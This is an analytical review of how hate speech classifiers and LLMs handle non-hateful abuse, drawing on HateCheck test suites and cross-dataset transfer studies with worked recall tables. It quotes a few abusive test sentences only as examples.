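A hate detector should clearly not flag the cauliflower sentence. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) explains functional tests with an even simpler example, in which a model should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza." It is harder to say whether an abuse detector should flag "I hate pizza."

Most of the label sets described earlier imply that a classifier shouldn't flag hostility toward objects. AbusEval requires a human victim, and the Wikipedia annotators would rarely label a dislike of pizza as toxic. Even OLID's broader label probably wouldn't cover a complaint about food that contains no swear words.

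Abuse of an object can sometimes hurt a person. If someone posts "This painting is garbage" under a student's first exhibition, the student suffers. The same is true of contempt for a person's house, cooking or wedding dress. HateCheck can't include such cases because its sentences come without any surrounding conversation, and a sentence like "All cocktails like these are vile" doesn't obviously hurt anyone.

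Flagging an insult to an object, as in the cauliflower sentence, is therefore a false positive for hate and, under most definitions, for abuse. The figures in the first row of the table are not miss rates, so the calculations below leave them out.

### From correct answers to missed abuse

In the other two rows, each figure is also the system's miss rate when it is used to detect abuse. Perspective, for example, left 84.6% of the insults to individuals unflagged. That is correct if the task is to find hate, but a site using the same score to find abuse would have missed those insults.

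The two tests together contain 127 insults. Used to detect abuse, the Davidson-trained model would have missed 40 of them (31%), the Founta-trained model 73 (57%), Perspective 94 (74%) and SiftNinja 126 (99%). Perspective ranks third of the four, although it was the best hate detector by both recall and overall accuracy.

To see what this could mean on a real site, imagine 1,000 abusive posts, of which 300 are hate speech, 500 attack individuals for other reasons and 200 attack professions. Assume that each system catches the same share of each kind as it did on HateCheck. For hate speech, the recall figures are 75.5%, 65.5%, 89.5% and 9.0%. Perspective would then flag 300 × 0.895 = 268.5 hateful posts, 500 × 0.154 = 77 attacks on individuals and 200 × 0.371 = 74.2 attacks on professions, or about 420 posts altogether. (Because of rounding, some rows of the table don't add up exactly.)

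| System | Hate speech (of 300) | Abuse of individuals (of 500) | Abuse of professions (of 200) | Total flagged | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT, Davidson's tweets** | 227 | 362 | 129 | 717 | 283 |
| **BERT, Founta's tweets** | 197 | 223 | 81 | 500 | 500 |
| **Perspective, "identity attack"** | 269 | 77 | 74 | 420 | 580 |
| **SiftNinja** | 27 | 0 | 3 | 30 | 970 |

The best of the four hate detectors misses more than half of the abuse aimed at objects, individuals and professions. About 549 of Perspective's 580 misses are posts that its identity attack score was not designed to find, so better hate detection would hardly help, and a perfect hate detector would miss 700 posts.

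The Davidson-trained model catches the most abuse, but it isn't a good abuse detector. It flags 75.5% of the hateful posts and 70% of the others, so it barely distinguishes between the two. It also flags most neutral mentions of protected groups, so a moderator using it would catch most of the abuse in this example along with many harmless posts about Muslims and gay people.

Perspective's recall for abuse depends on how much of the abuse is hate speech. If attacks on individuals and professions keep their 5:2 ratio, Perspective flags 21.6% of the abuse that isn't hate speech. Its overall recall is then 0.216 + 0.679*h*, where *h* is the share of abuse that is hate speech, and it misses more than half of the abuse when *h* is below about 42%. In the Contextual Abuse Dataset, *h* is 52% if all identity-directed abuse counts as hate speech. With that dataset's mix, and with attacks on affiliations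 as a proxy for attacks on professions, Perspective would catch about 60% of the abuse. On a site where most abuse consists of personal quarrels, it would do much worse than in the example.

These figures apply only to Perspective's identity attack score. Perspective also has a toxicity score, which covers other insults and profanity, and a site that wanted to find all abuse could have used that. A site that chose the identity attack score because it does well on a hate speech test would be wrong to assume that it also covers bullying.

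### Why would a hate-trained classifier flag "You make me sick"?

The Davidson-trained model's result on individuals is odd because most of its non-hateful training examples are offensive tweets, so it should have learned not to classify insults as hateful. Röttger and colleagues don't explain the result. The hypothesis below fits the published figures, but nobody seems to have tested it.

Vocabulary is a likely factor. Davidson's offensive class is full of swearing, and the model may have learned that rude tweets with swear words are usually not hate speech. That would explain why it correctly classified 99% of HateCheck's harmless sentences containing profanity. But HateCheck tests profanity separately, so its insults to individuals probably contain little of it. "You make me sick" is hostile without being vulgar, and the offensive class probably had few tweets like it. The model may therefore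 have treated it as more similar to the hateful tweets, some of which express disgust in plain words.

Class weighting could then have led the model to flag hostile tweets without swearing as hateful. With the weights described earlier, an ideally trained model flags any kind of tweet that has more than a 5.8% chance of being hateful, so it would flag these tweets even if only one in ten of them was hateful.

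Weighting can't be the only cause, because the Founta-trained model had a slightly larger multiplier, about 19, but flagged far fewer insults to individuals (45% against 72%). The difference must come from the tweets or their labels. Founta's dataset includes tens of thousands of ordinary tweets, and some presumably contain anger without swearing. That would have given the model more evidence that such anger isn't hate speech.

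The training labels may also have contributed to the model's errors on insults to professions. The definition given to Davidson's crowd workers, read literally, covers hatred of artists. If the workers applied it that way, HateCheck counts the model as wrong for following its training labels.

Two experiments would help settle this. Researchers could train the same model without class weights and run it on HateCheck, or they could add mild swear words to the insults and see whether the model still flags them. Röttger and colleagues trained unweighted versions with the original labels, but only to compare them with earlier work, and they report results only on tweets. The experiments would take little computing time, since an average training run on Davidson's data took the team about 17 minutes.

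### The same tests in ten other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extends the suite to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with 36,582 sentences. A native-speaking expert for each language wrote the sentences, adapting the English ones instead of translating them literally. The suite includes the tests on objects, individuals and non-protected groups, with sentences such as the Polish equivalent of "I hate you" and the German equivalent of "I really can't stand politicians like you."

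The team fine-tuned XTC, a multilingual model, on hate speech datasets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, then tested it in those languages and seven others in which it had no hate speech training. The table shows the percentage of sentences XTC left unflagged, rounded down to a whole number. For individuals and non-protected groups, this is again the miss rate for abuse.

| Language | Objects | Individuals | Non-protected groups |
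|---|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | 86% | 92% | 70% |
| **Polish** | 87% | 90% | 61% |
| **Italian** | 73% | 60% | 56% |
| **French** | 72% | 72% | 55% |
| **Dutch** | 73% | 66% | 47% |
| **Portuguese** | 70% | 55% | 44% |
| **Mandarin** | 70% | 52% | 38% |
| **German** | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| **Arabic** | 53% | 56% | 27% |
| **Hindi** | 49% | 41% | 26% |

In all ten languages, XTC flagged insults to non-protected groups more often than insults to individuals or objects. Perspective showed the same pattern in English. This suggests that hate-trained classifiers often react to hostile remarks about any group, protected or not. This unintended behavior is useful for finding all abuse but unreliable, since XTC's miss rate for insults to non-protected groups ranges from 26% in Hindi to 70% in Spanish.

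The differences between languages reflect XTC's general tendency to flag text more than how well it distinguishes targets. It flagged too much in Hindi and Arabic, where it marked even positive sentences about protected groups as hateful more than half the time. It flagged too little in Spanish and Polish, and missed more than half of the Spanish sentences that express hate with a slur. The sentences also differ between languages, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

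XTC also partly tests the hypothesis about class weights. The team trained it without them, yet it flagged 40% of the Italian insults to individuals and nearly 45% of the Portuguese ones, so a hate-trained classifier can flag ordinary insults without weighting. But between 31.5% and 41.8% of the tweets in XTC's training sets were hateful, compared with 5.8% in Davidson's, so weighting would have made little difference to XTC. Its results therefore can't show how much weighting affected the Davidson-trained model.

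Human annotators made similar mistakes. Three native speakers checked each sentence, and the majority disagreed with the expert's label for 21% of the sentences in French, compared with less than 1% in Italian. The experts reviewed the disagreements and attributed the vast majority to annotators not following the guidelines. Annotators often confused hate speech with other abuse and labelled abuse of non-protected targets as hateful, against their instructions. English HateCheck's annotators made few such errors, but they had spent a week training, with individual feedback on 100 practice sentences.

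This matters for training data as well as tests. Crowd workers labelled most of the large datasets, usually with less guidance than the multilingual annotators had. Some insults to politicians or ex-partners have probably been labelled hateful by mistake, and a model trained on those labels would learn to flag similar insults. Such errors would make a hate speech classifier look better at finding other abuse than its definition of hate speech implies.

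### Test sentences written by a language model

HateCheck's sentences are short and plain, averaging about nine words. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HateCheck*, argue that this makes them unlike real posts, and that templates ignore the different things people say about different groups. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model to write new sentences for 24 of the 29 tests, leaving out the five on misspellings. A second model then checked whether each sentence suited its test, which cut the total from 5,874 to 4,731.

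The test suite written by GPT-3.5 has more varied wording than HateCheck but fewer sentences for studying abuse of individuals or professions. It has 133 sentences that are not about a protected group, compared with 292 in HateCheck, and both counts include harmless swearing. GPT-3.5 wrote 40 sentences per test for each protected group, but only one batch for each test without a protected group.

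The checking step also affected which of these sentences were kept, because the checking model had to classify a set of statements about each one as true. For the three tests on abuse of non-protected targets, one of those statements was that the text "contains hate speech", although the correct label for every sentence in these tests is non-hateful. Jin and colleagues presumably used the statement as a rough check for hostility, but it kept only the insults that a model had already mistaken for hate speech. This may have made the three tests harder for other hate detectors.

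The instructions for the third test are also a problem, because they asked GPT-3.5 for abuse of "non-minority groups", which isn't the same as non-protected groups. The example that Jin and colleagues print for this test calls for the eradication of all heterosexuals and is labelled non-hateful. HateCheck's own definition includes sexual orientation as a protected characteristic and makes no exception for majorities, so the label is wrong by that definition. It would be right under a definition that excludes dominant groups, as the Dynamic dataset's does. A model that flags the sentence may have been following the definition it was given.

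Jin and colleagues tested GPT-HateCheck on HateBERT, which they describe as a hate speech detector. But the version they used was fine-tuned on OLID's offensive tweets, so it was trained to detect abuse. Flagging "You make me sick" is consistent with that training, but both suites count it as an error. HateBERT was less accurate on HateCheck than on GPT-HateCheck for seven of the 11 non-hateful tests, and more accurate for three. Some of its errors on these tests would be correct answers if the task were to find abuse.

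### Short sentences and small samples

Röttger and colleagues warn that good results on a functional test show only that a system lacks one particular weakness. A detector might handle "You make me sick" correctly and still fail on a long, sarcastic post about a colleague. It might also fail on the test sentence but catch real abuse, which often contains cues that the test sentences lack, such as swearing, usernames and earlier messages in an argument.

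*Checking HateCheck* shows that a passing score can be weak evidence that a model classifies hate speech well. Luz de Araujo and Roth fine-tuned BERT on half of HateCheck's sentences, and its accuracy on the rest rose sharply. When they withheld a single test from training, performance on that test still improved, probably because the model had seen similar ones. When they withheld a whole class of related tests, such as all three on non-protected targets, performance on that class did not improve on average. The fine-tuned models also got worse at classifying real tweets.

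Some of the new errors came from the design of the tests. HateCheck includes hateful sentences with a space between every letter, a common trick for evading filters, but no harmless sentences spaced this way. Before training on the suite, one model classified a tweet requesting a scholarship, typed with spaces between the letters, as harmless with 98% confidence. Afterwards, it classified the tweet as hateful with 99% confidence. In another case, a model switched to "hateful" for a boastful threat that annotators had labelled non-hateful. Luz de Araujo and Roth suggest that this happened because threats in HateCheck are always hateful. Some are not, such as "I will hurt you", which appears among the non-hateful insults to individuals, but they are few compared with the 273 hateful threats.

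The small number of sentences also makes the percentages imprecise. Perspective left 55 of 65 insults to individuals unflagged (95% Wilson confidence interval 74% to 91%) and 39 of 62 insults to non-protected groups (50% to 74%). If the true rates were at the lower end of both intervals, Perspective would catch about 498 of the 1,000 abusive posts in the worked example instead of 420, so it would still miss just over half.

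The difference between the two BERT models on individuals is too large to be explained by the sample size, since the intervals, 18% to 40% and 43% to 67%, don't overlap. But these calculations treat the sentences as a random sample of insults, and they aren't one. One researcher wrote most of HateCheck in three weeks, with two colleagues reviewing the style, and a different author would have chosen different insults. Testing classifiers on real abusive posts would avoid this problem, though the labels would be less certain.

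## How well does a classifier trained on one kind of label find the other?

In cross-dataset tests, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another, using real posts instead of sentences written for the test. Running a hate-trained classifier on posts labeled for abuse shows how much other abuse it misses. All hate speech is abuse, so an abuse-trained classifier should also detect hate speech, and running it on hate speech shows whether it does.

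Classifiers usually score lower on the other kind of label, whichever kind they were trained on. Girón and colleagues describe the drops as dramatic and attribute them to classifiers learning the quirks of one dataset, such as its vocabulary and its annotators' habits. *PersonaHate* (late 2026) still lists poor transfer between datasets as a common failure of hate speech detectors.

### Several things change at once

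A classifier trained on hate speech labels may do well on its own dataset and badly on one labelled for abuse. The difference in labels may be the cause, since the classifier was trained not to flag insults to groups that aren't protected, such as artists. But the second dataset may also cover other topics, such as party politics instead of migration, or come from another platform, where people write differently. Its share of positive texts is probably different too.

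A difference in the share of abusive posts can change a score even if the classifier behaves the same way. For example, a classifier that flags 80% of abusive posts and 10% of harmless ones has an F1 on abuse of 0.84 if half the posts are abusive. If one post in ten is abusive, its F1 is 0.59, because there are more harmless posts to flag by mistake and fewer abusive ones to find.

Researchers also have to convert each dataset's labels to a common pair, and they disagree about what to do with the "offensive" class, where much of the abuse without a protected target ends up:

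- Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, merge it with hate speech as the positive class.
- Paschalides and colleagues count HateXplain's offensive posts as non-hate, together with the normal ones.
- Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023), in *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, drop it and keep only hateful and normal tweets.
- *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) drops HateXplain's offensive posts but splits Davidson's. An offensive tweet counts as hate if at least one annotator voted for hate, and the rest go. These promoted tweets make up 69.8% of its hate examples from Davidson's data.

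Dropping the offensive class makes the remaining task easier and the labels cleaner. It also removes most of the insults that a classifier trained on hate speech labels might miss, so a good score on such a test doesn't show whether the classifier can detect them.

Caselli and colleagues distinguish generalisability from portability in the 2020 preprint of *HateBERT*. Generalisability is how well a model does on new data labelled for the same thing under the same guidelines, while portability is how well it does on data labelled for something related but different. They warn that their cross-dataset tests measure portability and provide little evidence about generalisability.

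### From hate labels to abuse

Those tests use three Twitter datasets: HatEval (hate speech), OLID (offensive language) and AbusEval (abuse). Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each dataset and tested it on the other two. In the preprint, BERT trained on HatEval had a macro-F1 of 0.590 on AbusEval, compared with 0.724 for BERT trained on AbusEval.

Macro-F1 doesn't show whether the extra errors were misses or false alarms. In the 2021 version of the paper, Caselli and colleagues added precision and recall for the positive class, which do show this. On AbusEval, the HatEval-trained model had a precision of 43.8% and a recall of 24.1%. The test set has 860 tweets, 178 of them abusive, so the model must have flagged 98 tweets, of which 43 were abusive. The same arithmetic gives counts for the other two models, though those for the AbusEval-trained model are approximate because they rely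 on an average over several runs.

| BERT trained on | Tweets flagged (of 860) | Abusive tweets found (of 178) | Abusive tweets missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval (hate) | 98 | 43 (24%) | 135 | 55 |
| AbusEval (abuse) | About 130 | About 85 (48%) | About 93 | About 45 |
| OLID (offensive language) | 239 | 122 (69%) | 56 | 117 |

The loss therefore consists almost entirely of misses. The hate-trained model raised about as many false alarms as the abuse-trained one but found half as many abusive tweets. However, the abuse-trained model also missed about half the abuse, even though its training data matched the test data in labels, topics and platform, so not all of the hate-trained model's 135 misses are due to hate labels.

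We would expect a model trained on HatEval to miss some of the abuse in OLID, because HatEval's labels count abuse of anyone other than women and migrants as negative. The difference in topics is also a reason to expect misses. Half of OLID's tweets came from political searches, and a model trained on tweets about women and migrants has seen few insults to "liberals" under any label. The test can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the topics.

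OLID and AbusEval allow a cleaner comparison because they label the same tweets and differ only in definition. Of OLID's 240 offensive tweets, the model trained on AbusEval found 101 (42%) and the model trained on OLID found about 171 (71%). Even a perfect detector of AbusEval's category would find only 178 (74%). Training on a narrower label thus lowers recall on a wider task even when the texts are the same. But the tweets that are offensive and not abusive include untargeted swearing, so this pair of datasets doesn't show whether a model trained on the narrower label misses insults aimed at professions or private individuals.

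Caselli and colleagues ran the same tests on HateBERT, a version of BERT that they had trained further on about 1.5 million Reddit comments from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. After fine-tuning on HatEval, HateBERT found only 34 of the 178 abusive tweets, nine fewer than plain BERT, so the extra training on Reddit comments didn't make up for fine-tuning on hate labels.

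### Is it the label or the share of positive texts?

Koufakou, Pamungkas and colleagues (2020) ran a larger set of cross-dataset tests in *HurtBERT*. They were trying to improve BERT by adding a dictionary of hurtful words, but they also report results for plain BERT, trained on six datasets and averaged over five runs. They merged hateful with abusive or offensive labels wherever a dataset had both. One researcher worked on both this paper and *HateBERT*, so the two sets of tests aren't fully independent. The table shows macro-F1, and the bottom row gives the score of a program that never flags anything.

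| BERT trained on | Share of positive texts | Tested on AbusEval | Tested on OLID | Tested on Founta | Tested on HatEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HatEval** (hate) | 42% | 0.562 | 0.565 | 0.570 | 0.533 |
| **Waseem and Hovy** (racism, sexism) | 31% | 0.521 | 0.511 | 0.512 | 0.524 |
| **Davidson** (hate and offensive) | 83% | 0.577 | 0.663 | 0.849 | 0.515 |
| **AbusEval** (abuse) | 21% | 0.659 | 0.638 | 0.707 | 0.579 |
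| **OLID** (offensive) | 33% | 0.663 | 0.739 | 0.874 | 0.535 |
| **Founta** (hateful and abusive) | 19% | 0.672 | 0.753 | 0.916 | 0.532 |
| *Flag nothing* | | 0.442 | 0.402 | 0.449 | 0.367 |

On the three test sets that contain general abuse, the two hate-trained models score between 0.51 and 0.57, not far above a program that flags nothing. The models trained on AbusEval, OLID and Founta score between 0.64 and 0.92. The Founta model scores slightly higher on AbusEval than the AbusEval model does, probably because Founta's dataset is about seven times as large.

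Swamy and colleagues propose a different explanation for such patterns. They trained BERT on four of these datasets and noticed that models trained on a larger share of positive texts tended to transfer better. Davidson's data, at 77% positive in their version, produced a model that scored 0.916 on Founta's tweets. The model trained on Waseem and Hovy's data, at 26%, came last on every other dataset. But that dataset was also the only one of the four with hate labels alone, so its poor showing fits either explanation. (It had shrunk, too. So many tweets had disappeared from Twitter that only 17 of the 1,972 racist ones were left, which makes the resulting model mostly a sexism detector.)

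The share of positive texts in the training data probably matters somewhat, but it can't be the main reason that hate-trained models do badly on abuse. HatEval has a higher share (42%) than OLID (33%) or Founta's data (19%), yet it transfers much worse to general abuse than either. AbusEval has one of the lowest shares in the table and transfers fairly well.

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021), in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models*, tested four kinds of model on nine public English datasets. After standardising the label names, they found that classifiers trained on "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" labels transferred better to other datasets than those trained on "hate speech". They then trained a separate model to predict how well each of 1,698 classifiers would transfer. A classifier first had to do well on its own dataset, but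 the training label, the target label and the share of unfamiliar words in the new dataset were also important. This is some evidence that labels matter in their own right, although nine datasets are too few to separate the effect of the labels from the habits of the teams that assigned them.

Bourgeade and colleagues attribute the advantage of the general labels to the fact that people often express toxicity and abuse with recognisable words, and the same swear words turn up everywhere. If that is the reason, the advantage may not extend to insults without swear words, such as "Artists are parasites to our society".

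### From abuse labels to hate

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko tested the opposite direction. They fine-tuned BERT on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or normal, then ran it on tweets from Founta's dataset and from Waseem and Hovy's. The overall macro-F1 was about 0.90, but 72% of the positive tweets in the test came from Founta's abusive class, and the model did far worse on the other positive tweets. The table compares it with a second abuse-trained model, which Swamy and colleagues trained on OLID and ran on the same two datasets.

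| Share of tweets flagged | BERT trained on Wikipedia toxicity | BERT trained on OLID |
|---|---|---|
| Founta, abusive | 94% | 97% |
| Founta, hateful | 62% | 78% |
| Waseem and Hovy, racist | 35% | 53% (only 17 tweets) |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexist | 26% | 43% |
| Founta, normal | 4% | 9% |

Both models found nearly all the general abuse but missed much of the hate speech. The Wikipedia-trained model missed 38% of the hateful tweets and 74% of the sexist ones.

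To find out why, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used the program that had sorted the Wikipedia comments into 20 topics. They read the ten most typical words of each topic and grouped the topics into three categories: general conversation (26% of the comments), swearing and identity groups (20%), and matters specific to Wikipedia, such as editing and deleting articles (54%). Then they assigned the tweets to the same topics.

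In a topic made up almost entirely of swear words, the classifier flagged at least 99% of the abusive, hateful, racist and sexist tweets, but also about three quarters of the few normal ones. Only 8% of the hateful tweets belonged to this topic, and recall was much lower in other topics. It was 43% on hateful tweets that resembled talk about Wikipedia editing.

Some of what the classifier learned from Wikipedia evidently did not help on Twitter. More than half of its training comments were about running an encyclopedia, and nearly all of those were harmless. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko removed the harmless ones and retrained the classifier, recall rose from 62% to 67% on hateful tweets, from 35% to 40% on racist ones and from 26% to 30% on sexist ones. It also flagged slightly fewer normal tweets, and its score on Wikipedia comments stayed the same. Tripling the training data while keeping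 the class balance fixed made no difference.

With equal numbers of toxic and normal comments, the classifier caught more of the hate speech but also wrongly flagged more normal tweets than it did with ten normal comments for each toxic one. Macro-F1 hardly reflected this trade-off, at 0.896 with equal classes and 0.899 with the ten-to-one ratio.

Better topics therefore raised recall by about five points, but the classifier still missed 70% of the sexist tweets. Some of these misses are correct under a definition of toxicity, since Waseem and Hovy's sexist class includes mild remarks that their outside reviewer didn't consider sexist and that Wikipedia's annotators are unlikely to have called toxic. Founta's hateful tweets are a fairer test, and the classifier still missed a third of them. A classifier trained on abuse can't be relied on to detect hate speech, particularly when it is politely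 worded.

### Why did abuse labels beat hate labels at finding hate?

Caselli and colleagues also report a result that seems to show the opposite. On HatEval's test set, BERT trained on AbusEval had a macro-F1 of 0.611, while BERT trained on HatEval had 0.480. Taken at face value, this means that training on abuse labels works better than training on hate speech labels for detecting hate speech against women and migrants.

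In the preprint, the HatEval-trained model had an F1 of 0.633 on hateful tweets and 0.328 on the others. Those figures imply that it flagged about 97% of the hateful tweets and about 80% of the rest. The AbusEval-trained model caught only 57% of the hateful tweets but wrongly flagged only about a third of the others, which gave it a higher macro-F1. A moderator who wanted to miss as little hate speech as possible would still have been better off with the HatEval-trained model, but would have had many more non-hateful tweets to read.

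Bourgeade and colleagues suspect a large shift between HatEval's training and test sets. *Self-Train, Then Buy* cites earlier work on one form of this shift, in which annotators labelled tweets with certain hashtags or terms as hate at different rates in the two official sets. If a hashtag nearly always goes with hate in training and much less often in the test, a model that has learned this association will flag too many test tweets as hate.

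The tests by Bourgeade and colleagues support this explanation. They split HatEval into tweets about women and tweets about immigrants, then trained five models on each part. On immigrants, the models scored between 0.38 and 0.42. The same five models scored between 0.57 and 0.69 on those HatEval tweets when trained on Founta's hateful and normal tweets. The researchers had dropped Founta's abusive class, so the improvement came from replacing HatEval's training set rather than from a wider definition.

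Koufakou and colleagues found the same pattern in a weaker form. On tweets about migrants, BERT scored 0.569 when trained on AbusEval and 0.463 when trained on HatEval. On tweets about women, the AbusEval-trained model scored lower, at 0.572 against 0.598. They split each dataset themselves, using 70% of the texts for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing. If they drew HatEval's test tweets at random from the whole dataset, the shift between the official sets should have disappeared, and the poor result on migrants would need another explanation.

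### New targets, same definition

Two other studies kept the same definition but changed who the tweets were about. For *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022), Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz collected 100,000 tweets each in English and Turkish, with 20,000 per language on each of religion, gender, race, politics and sport. Annotators labelled every tweet as hate, offensive or normal.

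Their definition of hate covers threats and incitement against people because of "some identifying trait or characteristic", but doesn't list the traits. Insults and humiliation count as offensive whoever the target is. The two classes therefore differ mainly in severity, and the English set has about as many hateful tweets on politics (1,610) and sport (1,434) as on religion (1,427).

Toraman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on text about one subject, tested it on another, and divided its score by that of a model trained on the second subject. They call this the recovery ratio. In English, a model trained on religion had a recovery ratio of 98% on politics and 97% on sport, and one trained on gender had 99% on both. The average over all pairs was 96% in English and 92% in Turkish. Models trained on sport transferred worst, possibly because of the slang.

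These scores are high, but they are weighted F1 scores, which can hide poor performance on hateful tweets. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size, and only 8% of the English tweets about politics are hateful. If a model's F1 on hateful tweets fell by 0.3 while the other classes stayed the same, the weighted score would drop by about 0.024, and the recovery ratio would still be 97%. The training labels also covered insults of every kind, regardless of protected status. The study therefore suggests that classifiers trained on such labels transfer well from religion to politics, but it doesn't test labels that restrict hate to protected groups.

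*DoDo Learning* (Williams, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studied abuse of public figures in Britain. Its dataset has 28,000 tweets that mentioned the accounts of members of parliament (MPs) or of footballers in England's top men's and women's leagues, with 7,000 each for male MPs, female MPs, male footballers and female footballers. Annotators labelled each tweet positive, neutral, critical or abusive. Criticism had to give a reason connected with the person's actions, while abuse included threats, insults, mockery and dehumanising comparisons on any grounds.

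The test tweets are a random sample, so they show how often each group received abuse. About 13% of tweets mentioning male MPs and 12% of those mentioning female MPs were abusive, compared with 3% for male footballers and 1% for female footballers. The researchers didn't label identity attacks separately, but a preliminary keyword search suggested that these made up a relatively small share of the abuse. Most of the abuse was apparently the kind that a hate speech label leaves out, such as insults over a vote or a missed penalty.

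Williams and colleagues fine-tuned deBERTa, a successor to BERT, on two of the groups and tested it on the other two. The last column shows results for the model trained on tweets from the test groups. Macro-F1 averages the scores for all four labels, so it reflects how well the model detects praise and criticism as well as abuse.

| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 of a model trained on the tested groups |
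|---|---|---|---|
| Footballers | MPs | 0.576 | 0.682 |
| MPs | Footballers | 0.560 | 0.654 |
| Men | Women | 0.724 | 0.722 |
| Women | Men | 0.690 | 0.718 |

Models' scores fell by about 0.1 when they were tested on tweets to people in a different profession from those in the training data, but barely changed when they were tested on tweets to people of the other sex. Sex is a protected characteristic and profession usually isn't, but transfer depended on what the tweets were about. Tweets to MPs were longer and often argued about policy, and about half were critical. Tweets to footballers were mostly praise. Models transferred better between groups whose tweets had more similar vocabulary (a correlation of 0.7). Part of the gap between professions may come from the annotation, since crowd workers labelled the football tweets and a small trained team labelled the MP tweets. Agreement was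 lower for football (a kappa of 0.50, against 0.67).

BERT's score fell by 0.13 when it moved from HatEval's hate labels to AbusEval, which changed both the topic and the definition. DeBERTa's score fell by 0.09 to 0.11 when the definition stayed the same and the profession changed from football to parliament. The comparison is loose because one case has two labels and the other has four, but it suggests that a change of topic alone could account for a large part of the HatEval drop.

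If a classifier misses abuse because the topic is unfamiliar, a small amount of new labelled data may fix the problem. When Williams and colleagues continued training a model on tweets about a new group, its performance improved notably after 125 tweets in almost every case, and little more after 500. A model trained on 3,000 tweets from all four groups together scored 0.701 on the whole test set, compared with 0.612 to 0.676 for models trained on 3,000 tweets from a single group. Using all 12,000 tweets raised the score only to 0.731. A site with an existing abuse detector could probably extend it to a new set of targets with a few days of labelling. For a classifier trained on hate speech, the new labels would also have to contradict what it had learned, which the study didn't test.

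### The controlled test that is missing

A BERT model trained on HatEval missed 76% of the abusive tweets in AbusEval. This is the most direct figure available for how a hate-trained classifier performs on real abuse, but it combines misses with different causes and targets. Some of the missed tweets may have attacked protected groups other than women and migrants, the only groups HatEval's labels cover, and Caselli and colleagues don't break down the misses by target. Swamy's, Koufakou's and Fortuna's teams also compared whole datasets, so none of these studies shows how much of the missed abuse was aimed at a profession, a political camp or a private individual.

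A controlled test would train the same model twice on the same texts, once with hate labels and once with abuse labels, and measure recall separately for each kind of target. Balkır and colleagues came close with their pairs of classifiers, but examined them mainly with sentences written for HateCheck, not with real abuse sorted by target.

Researchers could test this on the Contextual Abuse Dataset, whose labels already separate attacks on identities, affiliations and persons. They could train one model with only identity-directed abuse labelled positive and another with all three kinds labelled positive. Using the same texts for both would remove differences in topic, platform and annotators. The share of positive texts would still differ, since only about half of the abuse labels are identity-directed. To account for this, researchers could set each model's threshold so that both flag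 the same proportion of harmless comments, say 5%, before comparing how much abuse they find.

A third model, trained on the identity-directed abuse and the harmless comments but not on the attacks on affiliations and persons, would make the test more informative. If it found more abuse of affiliations than the hate-trained model, then labelling such abuse as negative teaches a classifier to ignore it, and relabelling the old data would help. If the two models did equally badly, the shortage of positive examples would be the more likely cause.

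The dataset is large enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. A test set of one fifth of the data would contain about 270 attacks on affiliations and 220 on persons, giving each recall figure a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. Each model would also need several training runs, because fine-tuning the same model twice on the same texts can give noticeably different results. Many of the labels depend on earlier messages, so all three models would need the conversation as input. Otherwise, some misses would be due to missing context rather than the training labels.

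## Do large language models and commercial moderation services keep abuse and hate apart?

With a large language model, an operator sets the boundary between hate speech and other abuse in a prompt instead of through training labels. Changing the boundary means rewriting the prompt, not relabelling thousands of texts. Girón and colleagues call this inference-based classification and say it copes well with datasets from different regions and annotation cultures. They also cite evidence that different models often disagree sharply about the same text, so these systems don't apply a single, stable definition of hate speech.

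Some disagreement is likely when a prompt uses the term "hate speech" without defining it. A model's training text includes laws, company policies and arguments in which people call any vicious remark hate speech. The model draws its boundary from some mixture of these, which nobody chose or wrote down. An operator can set the boundary by adding a definition, but this works only if the model follows it.

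### The insults that four models all call hate

Wang and Song sent every HateCheck sentence to four models from Chinese developers. Their prompt named the task as hate speech without defining the term, allowed the labels "hateful" and "non-hateful", and asked for a confidence score and a brief reason. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful and non-hateful sentences, was 0.966 for DeepSeek Flash, 0.965 for GLM-5.3-Flash, 0.959 for Hy4 Preview and 0.953 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

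All four models were wrong on the same 26 sentences. Wang and Song calculated that about 2.7 shared errors would be expected if the models erred independently, taking into account that some of HateCheck's tests are harder than others. The actual number was 9.5 times as high (95% interval 5.7 to 15.8). Of the 26 sentences, 24 are personal abuse or attacks on non-protected targets, such as "You are human garbage." and "She should be killed." HateCheck labels these 24 non-hateful, but all four models called them hateful.

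The 24 sentences that all four models wrongly called hateful give only a lower bound on each model's errors. HateCheck has 192 sentences that abuse objects, individuals or non-protected groups, so each model called at least 12.5% of them hateful. Each may also have mislabelled sentences that another model got right. Wang and Song don't give each model's score on these tests, but their other figures set an upper limit on its error rate.

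MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy, 0.953. If it caught every hateful sentence, it got 90.6% of the roughly 1,165 non-hateful sentences right and about 110 wrong. Of these errors, 27 were on sentences that quote hate speech to object to it, which leaves at most 83 errors on the 192 abusive sentences, or 43%. By similar arithmetic, the other three models each made at most about 80 errors on these sentences. All four models therefore labelled most of this abuse non-hateful, as HateCheck requires.

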